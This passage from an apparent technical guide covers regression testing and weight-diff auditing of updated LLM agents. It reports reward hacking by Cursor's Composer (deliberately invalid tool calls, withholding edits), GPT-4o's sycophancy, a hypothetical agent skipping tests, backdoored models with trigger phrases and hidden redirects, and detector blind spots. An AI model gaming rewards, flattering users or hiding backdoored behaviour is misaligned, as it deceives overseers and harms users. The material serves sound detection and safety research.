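A regression suite is a set of tests that the operator repeats after each update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen suite, a compact set of cases drawn from core workflows and past failures. The wording of an answer may change between versions, so the tester looks for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal or a new factual error.

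A test case for an agent needs more than a prompt. For the invented coding agent, a case could be an old bug, with a copy of the code from before anyone fixed it, the usual tools, and a scoring program that checks the log to see whether the agent ran the tests before it reported the task as finished.

Past incidents are a good source of test cases but are hard to repeat, because they depended on random choices by the model and on tools whose results have since changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that records each of these choices and results in a session, so that an engineer can replay some from the record and run the others live. In a trial with six recorded failures and simulated model replies, the resulting tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Chawla and Koul built the system to test changes in the software around a model. To test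 a new model, the operator would replay the tool results and run the model live, which works only until the model takes an action with no recorded result.

Fixed cases cover only the problems that somebody thought of. *RADE* (2026), a framework for safe deployment, recommends that operators test each update on a fresh set of cases too. A full programme for the coding agent could have four parts:

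- **Fixed cases:** 200 tasks, some of them from past failures, stay the same for months.
- **Paired runs:** the new version and version 0 both attempt every fixed case, with the same tools and settings.
- **Fresh probing:** another language model invents new tasks every night and looks for faults.
- **Live monitoring:** software scores the day's 400 real sessions.

Operators can also release an update in stages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes "shadow" and "canary" rollouts. In a shadow rollout, the new version processes real requests, but users never receive its output. In a canary rollout, it serves a small share of users first. The operator sets criteria in advance for accepting the update or rolling it back.

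### How many runs a test needs

If a version shows some behaviour with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of at least one case, the tester needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Suppose the coding agent has begun to delete failing tests in 0.5% of its sessions, or about two a day. The formula gives 598 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Each version is used for only one day, in 400 sessions, so even a monitor that never makes a mistake has a 13% chance of finding no case before the next version arrives. If 598 test runs produce no case, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, but only for tasks like those in the test.

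Telling two rates apart takes more runs. For versions with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation for the number of runs of each version is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the probability of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
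|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | about 97 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,800 |
| 90% and 89.5% | about 58,000 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

The top row shows the coding agent's whole decline over 30 nights, and the third row shows the decline from the first night alone. To detect the first night's decline, the company would have to run each version for the equivalent of 144 normal days. Comparing version 30 with version 0 would take fewer than 100 runs of each.

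Agent runs are also expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario at 90% power. A suite of 50 scenarios would then need 5,000 runs, costing $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 each. The estimate of 100 runs may be too low, since the formula above gives more than 200 runs per version to detect a fall from 90% to 80% at the same power. Bhardwaj's software reports "inconclusive" when there are too few runs to decide between pass and fail. It can also check results as they come in and stop early, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in trials with five models.

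### Comparing the same cases

Variation in task difficulty can hide a change. Pairing, which compares the two versions on the same tasks, removes much of this variation. Suppose version 0 runs the tests in 180 of the 200 fixed cases and version 30 does so in 170. If the two versions had attempted different tasks, this gap of five percentage points would have a p-value of 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 13% of the time.

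With paired results, the company can count the cases that changed. Say that 12 went from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass. McNemar's test uses only these 14 cases. If the update had made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is

$$2 \cdot \frac{1 + 14 + 91}{2^{14}} = 0.013$$

The same ten-case difference is now fairly strong evidence of a change.

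McNemar's test has a weakness when agents' choices are partly random. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which used it to compare ways of running code-repair agents, points out that the test treats each outcome as fixed and does not measure how much a repeated run would differ. If an agent runs the tests with probability 0.9 in every case, two runs of the same version disagree on average in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, or 36 out of 200. *RADE* proposes a simple statistic, the share of requests for which consecutive versions choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering or passing the request to a person. The same randomness affects this statistic, so a share of 18% could occur even if nothing has changed.

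Kaplan begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Kaplan tested small open models on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more computing resources than its task needs. In two of 40 combinations of model and settings, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, which is the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models' answers and little from the model that scored them, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better scorer.

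Repeated runs can't replace new cases. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but counted the six as one independent item, because answers to the same question tend to agree. If the company runs its 200 cases five times each, it has 1,000 runs but only 200 different tasks.

### Testing every night

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is reasonable if the company uses it once. If it runs 30 independent nightly tests and the agent never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is

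$$1 - 0.95^{30} = 0.79$$

Checking ten behaviours every night would mean 300 tests a month and about 15 false alarms. Engineers who investigate that many soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For one behaviour tested on 30 nights, each test must use a significance level of 0.05/30 = 0.0017. The chance of any false alarm in the month is then at most 5%, but distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 4,700 runs per version, twice as many as before. The company must also decide in advance how many tests it will do.

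Sequential tests avoid the second problem. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a method that resembles betting. In a simplified version for the coding agent, the company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and gives the same task to version 0 and the current version:

1. If only version 0 runs the tests, the company multiplies the stake by 1.4.
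2. If only the current version runs them, it multiplies the stake by 0.6.
3. If both or neither run them, the stake stays the same.
4. The company raises the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the versions behave alike, the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1/20, or 5%, chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The company can check the stake after every task and carry it over from one night to the next. If the current version's rate is 75% and version 0's is 90%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 80 pairs.

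In the full method, a small neural network learns from earlier results how to bet, and the auditor can set a tolerance for small, acceptable changes. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training, then tested whether their output had become more toxic. For Llama 3, one of the three, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5%.

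Live monitoring adds another source of error, because the judge that scores the agent is usually a language model too, and its provider may update it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a fixed set of human-scored examples, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The agent's new work cannot affect these examples, so a shift in their scores means the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with another model, the method identified the cause correctly in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. On the same kind of data, an ordinary test repeated after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

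### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains and tests its coding model, Composer, in a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests that includes its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it to users if there are no significant regressions from the previous version.

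Cursor also ran A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

Composer also learned two ways of avoiding penalties without doing better work. The first was to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so the failure was not penalized. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the problem.

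The second evasion was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits. The model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Such questions are often useful, so no single session looked wrong, but the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the share.

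Cursor used a better-balanced reward for an earlier model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns 0.75$p$ − 0.25(1 − $p$) = $p$ − 0.25 on average. The reward therefore favours making a suggestion when $p$ is above 25% and making none when it is below. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Composer's incentive to hold back never reversed in this way.

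An agent's success rate can improve while it avoids work. Suppose the agent makes an edit for 80 out of 100 requests and users keep 60 of the edits, or 75%. If it later makes an edit for only 60 out of 100 requests and users keep 50, the rate rises to 83% although users get less done. A regression suite should therefore measure both how often an agent acts and how well it does when it acts.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users object when the work is bad. This applies only to faults that users notice, and they can easily miss skipped tests.

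### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

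Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations, including the behavioural ones, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy.

The warning came from expert testers, who spend time with each new model before release. Some said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

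The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and the new training signal had already rewarded the model for answers people liked. A test that uses the same measure as the training cannot show that the measure is wrong. The company should therefore not rely on engineers' thanks both to train the coding agent and to check it.

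OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when test results are good and the concern is based on expert judgement.

### Safety before and after self-training

OpenAI's update used feedback from people, whereas the models tested in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Four of them used Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. The researchers gave each model the same safety tests before and after training. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench contain harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen contains requests for malicious code. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on the first two and of refusals on the third.

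| Original model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

HarmBench has 400 prompts, so the 4.5-point fall in the first row could, on its own, be due to chance. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 prompts, so falls of six to nine points are far beyond chance. On RedCode-Gen's 160 prompts, the smaller coding model went from 50 refusals to one.

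When the researchers repeated the training and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Comparing each version with the previous one can miss this kind of drift. Shao and colleagues also tried extra safety training on the first model in the table. Its HarmBench score recovered from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64.0%.

SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks built around its recent failures, is closer to the coding agent. Its overall rate of unsafe actions on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. That figure alone would have hidden both the worst change, a rise from 18.2% to 71.4% with phishing websites, and an improvement from 44.4% to 12.5% with "prove you are human" tests.

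A follow-up, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026), found a larger decline in models that were safer at the start. The researchers trained three small models from different families with two self-training methods. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rate fell 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and levelled off at 70% to 75% by step 500.

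Agents can also become less safe without any change to their weights. *SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had learned from experience through stored material with agents that had not. The experienced agents completed more tasks (47.2% against 35.7%) but had more safety failures (1,105 in 3,435 attempts, against 833). This is another reason to keep the text memory the same when comparing two versions.

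These experiments measured how often models did harmful things, and none used an operator's real session records. They do show that training aimed only at better performance can weaken safety. Shao and colleagues recommend that operators run safety tests before each change goes live and keep a tested way to return to an earlier state.

### Automated auditors

Writing new test cases by hand is slow, so researchers have begun using language models to write them. Petri, a leading tool, uses three models. The auditor receives a description of a behaviour and invents a situation that might bring it out, simulating the user and the results of tool calls. The target is the model under test. The judge then reads the conversation and scores the behaviour, usually from 1 to 10.

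*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much the results depend on what the auditor has in its context. The researchers used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with about 20 audits for each combination. One behaviour they audited for was reward hacking, in the form of cheating on impossible coding tasks.

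Reward hacking scores changed with the material auditors received, even though the targets stayed the same. When auditors received a real codebase to make their scenarios more realistic, the average score with Grok 4.5 as auditor fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. Scores rose in all four combinations when auditors instead received records of the target's work on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. In one case, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1.

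When Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only the abstract, scores still rose by most of the amount seen with the records, probably because the abstract describes the kind of situation in which models cheat. With differently worded instructions for the same behaviour, the records did not raise scores, but the codebase still lowered them in three of the four combinations. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

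An operator that improves its auditor between two updates could record a large change in a model that has stayed the same. To avoid this, it can run the same auditor and judge, with the same context, on both versions of the model. That does not help if the auditor is too weak to bring out the behaviour, because both versions will then score close to 1. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before the main test.

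Test situations can also come from real use. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI removes the old model's answer from past conversations and has the new model write another. The company studied about 1.3 million conversations and used this method to predict the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15, but some errors were much larger.

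Agent sessions are harder to replay, because a new action needs a new result from a tool. OpenAI tested the method on 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used coding agents, with another language model imitating the tools. At first, a model given the task of picking out the simulated sessions usually succeeded. When the imitating model had access to the code and to records of earlier tool calls, the other model failed 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

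### Rare triggers, recognised tests and leaked cases

Suppose the coding agent always skips the tests when a task mentions one particular customer, and never otherwise. If one task in 1,000 mentions that customer, the company needs to run 2,995 random tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the agent skip the tests at least once. An auditor who suspects the trigger needs only a few tasks that mention the customer. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviour, it relies on tests that people design to provoke a specific failure.

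More runs do not help if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, the model labelled nearly all those from traditional benchmarks as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replayed conversations are therefore much harder to recognise as tests than benchmarks are, though a model may still behave differently in them than in real use.

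A test can also miss a change because of the model's settings. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model could reason before answering, it answered the questions about self-interest about as well as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than that copy. An operator that tests its agent with long reasoning and then shortens the reasoning to save money could release a fault its tests missed. Kaplan recommends testing both with and without reasoning.

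Repeated tests can also change an agent that learns from its own work, because test sessions look like any other sessions and can end up in its training data. If the company stores its 200 nightly test runs with the 400 real ones, a third of the next update's training data comes from the test suite. The agent may then learn to run the tests on those 200 tasks and still skip them elsewhere. Kaplan cites an experiment with a similar result, in which a misaligned model given extra safety training on chat-style prompts did well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

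Yesterday's real sessions are the most realistic material for a replay test, but the company has just trained the new version on them. The company could set aside a random 40 of the 400 sessions each day and never train on them, giving it 1,200 clean sessions after 30 days. Test runs need a separate store that the training software cannot read. If the pass rate rises on the old fixed cases but not on fresh ones, the fixed cases have probably leaked into the training data.

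Even without a leak, passing an acceptance check may be a weak predictor of later performance. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that improve by rewriting their stored instructions. The checks used to accept or reject changes agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules let fewer harmful changes through but did not make the checks more accurate.

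## Reading an update from weights, activations and token scores

Behavioural tests can miss a fault with a rare trigger, as when the coding agent skips the tests for only one customer. But the company also has the weights of every version. Whatever an update taught the agent is contained in the difference between the weights before and after it, even if no behavioural test involves that customer.

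Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to version control, which lets software developers read the lines that changed instead of the whole program. Weight differences are not readable like code, so an auditor has to translate them into understandable terms. The auditor can work from the weights, the activations (the vectors a model computes while it processes text), or the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

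### From a weight difference to a list of words

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into an output vector $Wa$. After an update, the output for the same input differs by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W$ is the weight difference. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits $\Delta W$ into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each part responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and moves the output along one direction, $u_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the part's strength, and the strongest part comes first. Suppose $\sigma_1 = 3$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.5$, and an input has components of 2 along $v_1$ and 4 along $v_2$. The update then moves the output by 3 × 2 = 6 along $u_1$ and 0.5 × 4 = 2 along $u_2$.

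The number of parts equals the rank. One night's rank-16 adapter has at most 16 parts per matrix, while the difference between versions 0 and 30 can have up to 480, so a nightly difference is much easier to read.

The monthly difference, though, can make it easier to find a habit that training reinforces every night. Suppose each night's adapter contains 16 parts. One part, for skipping tests, has strength 1 and always lies along the same two directions. The other 15 have strength 3 and point in new, unrelated directions every night. The habit is the weakest part on any single night, but over 30 nights it adds up to strength 30 while the other 450 parts stay at 3, so it becomes the strongest. Something the agent learned on only one night would be easier to find in that night's difference.

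An auditor should take the singular value decomposition of the product $BA$ rather than compare the stored matrices $B$ and $A$, because doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ changes both files but not the update. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) computes this decomposition without forming the large product. It factors the thin matrices as $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The small matrix $M = R_B R_A^\top$, which is 16 by 16 for a rank-16 adapter, has the same nonzero singular values as $BA$. Multiplying the left singular vectors of $M$ by $Q_B$ and the right ones by $Q_A$ gives the singular vectors of $BA$.

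The auditor can turn a direction into words by using the model's own last step. Each layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row $e_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The auditor can apply the same multiplication to any direction $u$ in the stream and use the products $e_v \cdot u$ to rank all tokens by how well they match it, a technique known as the logit lens. If the best matches for a direction in the coding agent's update were "done", "finished" and "complete", the auditor would have a reason to examine how the agent ends its tasks.

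Such a list is only a hint. Later layers may transform a direction before it reaches the output. SVD does not determine the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$, because negating both gives the same product, so the list does not show whether the update made "done" more or less likely. It also does not show in which situations the change matters.

### An alarm along the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor a model while it works. Their method needs no examples of the fault and no access to the training data:

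1. For the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, subtract the old weights from the new ones.
2. Decompose each difference and keep its 20 strongest output directions, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run ordinary traffic through the new model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
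4. Flag any later input that has a token outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the alarm on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger phrase sets off. These models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In eight of nine setups, the alarm flagged at least 93% of the answers to prompts with the trigger, and false alarms stayed below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. They think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic, so the normal range already covered them. The alarm did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

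A habit learned from everyday work would be harder for the alarm to detect, for the same reason as those trigger words. Version 30 skips the tests before a quarter of its reports, so the habit would be part of the normal range from the start. The alarm is better suited to a rare condition, such as the one customer.

It also needs a lot of traffic. With $t$ directions, the chance that the $n$th ordinary input raises a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, because each direction has a highest and a lowest value and the newest input has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting each one. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so getting this bound down to 1% would take 256,000 inputs, or 640 days of the company's sessions. The bound overstates the risk, since one odd input tends to set several records at once. But each morning's new version has new directions, so the company would have to replay old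 sessions to set new ranges.

The same directions can be used for an open-ended search. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarised the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen did use emoji most often, but the number of directions was a poor measure of emoji use, since OLMo had fewer than Llama and used emoji far more often.

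Because OLMo's training data are public, the researchers could also check the summaries against the data. About 2% to 4% of the examples they sampled were political, yet no direction had a summary about politics. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a topic missing from the summaries was also missing from the training data.

### Average activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead of weights. Their Activation Difference Lens works like this:

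1. Give the old and new models the same 10,000 samples of random web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the old model's middle-layer activation from the new model's, and average the result over all samples.
3. Turn each average into words, either with the logit lens or with Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the average into a prompt that repeats a simple pattern, so that the model's next token shows what the vector stands for.
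4. Add a multiple of the average to the new model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts. This exaggerates whatever the update added.

The random web text is unrelated to the update, so the method can only find a bias that appears on almost any text. Narrowly trained models often have one. One model in the study was trained only on lists of numbers chosen to give it a love of cats. Patchscope returned "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and a joke about a barista turned into one about cats.

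The study covered 33 models with planted changes, with 1 to 32 billion weights each. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model. A language model acting as an auditor received the results of steps 3 and 4, could send five prompts to both versions, and then described what the training had been for. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For most of the models, a 2 meant the auditor had found the broad topic. The auditor scored at least 2 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. An auditor without the lens scored at least 2 for only 39% and at least 4 for only 1%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

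For five sets of false facts in two models, the researchers also compared the new model with the version from before any chat training. The auditor did about equally well, even though the difference then included all the changes from chat training.

### Dilution with ordinary data

Minder and colleagues question what these successes show. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error by always favouring cakes, even at the start of an unrelated web page. To test this, they took the average difference between the new and old models' activations and reset the new models' activations along that direction to the old models' values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their training data and two became better at predicting ordinary web text, which indicates that the readable trace was largely a sign of overfitting.

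Less uniform training data should then leave a fainter trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents of false facts and mixed in increasing amounts of web text. One web sample for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Some of the loss came from weaker learning. The smallest Llama model, for instance, gave no readable trace at the lowest dilution, but it had also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace.

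An agent's session records naturally dilute any one pattern with other material. In the coding agent's first night of training data, reports with tests outnumbered those without by nine to one. All 400 records involve programming, so an average over them would mostly reflect programming.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, respond to this objection with a method that reads token scores. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Activation Difference Lens. For a context $x$ and a token $v$, they compute how far the update raised the token's logit $\ell$:

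$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{new}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{old}}(x)$$

They do this at the first $T$ positions of $N$ texts. In each of these contexts, they note the $K$ tokens with the largest increase, a set called $\mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}$ for position $t$ of text $n$. Then they count how many of these sets each token belongs to:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in \mathcal{S}^{(n,t)}\big]$$

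$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The method returns the tokens with the highest counts. Kocher and colleagues suggest 1,000 texts, 30 positions and $K = 100$, which gives 30,000 contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would be in the top 100 about 30 times by chance. A token that an update raises a little in many contexts will have a far higher count, even if it never becomes likely enough to appear in an answer.

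The two methods were compared on one family of models, which had learned false facts about baking from documents mixed with up to twice as much web text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixing ratio, and an auditing model given its token list wrote better descriptions.

A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. They had then trained it to hide these beliefs. The token list pointed to at least a third of the 52. For example, it included "chocolate", which matches the false belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. That token had a share of 12.5%, which would be 3,750 of 30,000 contexts at the suggested settings.

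The list is easier to interpret if you already know the answers. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, but nothing in the list shows that the belief concerns one particular feature of that programming language. Further down, meaningful tokens were mixed with noise. For example, "poetry" had a share of 7.3%, slightly below "for" and "to". The results also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought out names of colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds" and "probability".

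For the coding agent, the best text would be old session records that stop just before the agent either runs the tests or reports that it has finished. At that point, the company can read each version's probabilities directly instead of estimating them from thousands of runs, although this is still only an open-loop comparison. Diff Mining counts tokens whose scores rose, but an agent that skips tests has partly learned not to write something, so the company should also subtract in the other direction to find tokens whose scores fell.

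A model can learn several things at once from one night's records. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. They tried it on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in program code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. This group reflects a small unrequested change, because nobody had meant to teach the model about headings.

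### Features shared by two models

A crosscoder is a small network that learns a common dictionary for two models. It receives both models' activations and has to rebuild them from a few features at a time. A feature is a pattern that often stands for something recognisable, such as apologies or legal language. Each feature $i$ has one vector for the old model and one for the new, and the lengths of these vectors show where it belongs:

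$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{old}}\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means the feature exists almost only in the new model.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small updates because only a few features can be active at once, and training reduces the total error fastest by using them for patterns that are common in both models. Two studies from early 2026 address this. In one, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model alone. In an artificial test where the true differences were known, this method found more of them but usually also produced more false ones.

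They then compared released models from different makers. Qwen3-8B had a feature for the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one for American superiority. Strengthening either feature shifted the model's answers accordingly. The researchers suggest that such a comparison could have revealed the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update before release, but did not test this.

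Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, deal with narrow updates to a single model. They add a term to the training loss that concerns only the difference between the old activation $a$ and the new activation $b$:

$$L_\Delta = \big\| (b - a) - (D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}})\, z \big\|^2$$

Here $z$ holds the strengths of the active features and the two matrices $D$ hold their vectors. This term leaves out the features set aside as shared, so the others have to account for the change. To make the change more visible, the training data include each version's answers to everyday prompts.

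The method found features behind the planted behaviour in all ten models the researchers tried, whereas earlier crosscoders found none with a comparable effect. It matched the Activation Difference Lens. The training mixture normally included the data used to plant the behaviour, but the researchers report similar results without that data.

The compute needed to train a crosscoder limits how often an operator can use one. This one was trained on about 200 million tokens, while Diff Mining reads 30,000 tokens with its suggested settings. The company could run Diff Mining every night and might use the crosscoder only for the monthly comparison with version 0.

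### Checking the difference against the brief

None of these methods can distinguish an intended change from an unrequested one. For example, if the company wants the agent to use a new logging library, the library's name should be among the raised tokens. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) addresses this with a task called update review. A language model reviewer receives a one-page summary of the weight difference, six example tasks and the brief. The reviewer must decide whether the update does anything relevant to security that the brief does not cover. Other researchers have trained models to describe their own weight differences, but here the reviewer is separate from the model under review.

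Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. Most of these updates were clean. The main backdoor was a redirect. If the task contained a secret phrase, such as "This is for the Beech trial", the generated code sent its request to an address ending in .invalid instead of .test. A fixed script wrote the page for each update, with 40 rows in each of two tables:

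- **Directions:** The script decomposes the weight differences of all matrices that write to the residual stream, scores the main directions against the vocabulary and lists the tokens that stand out.
- **Answer tokens:** The script takes 115 tokens from the reference answers to the example tasks. It feeds each one to the last layer's feed-forward block, once with the old weights and once with the new, and lists the five tokens that the change raises most.

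Both tables also give the number of clean reference updates that show the same thing. In one backdoored update, the row for "test" listed "invalid" first, followed by four other forms of the same word. None of the 22 clean reference updates raised "invalid" in that row. The page cannot show the secret phrase because the script checks only single tokens, not the conditions under which the model writes them.

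The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, flagged 40 of the 47 full fine-tunes with the main backdoor and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief permitted the redirect.

Performance on other changes was uneven:

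| Hidden change in the generated code | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid (main backdoor) | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| Callback address added to the request | 2 of 8 |
| Error check that no longer checks anything | 0 of 8 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |

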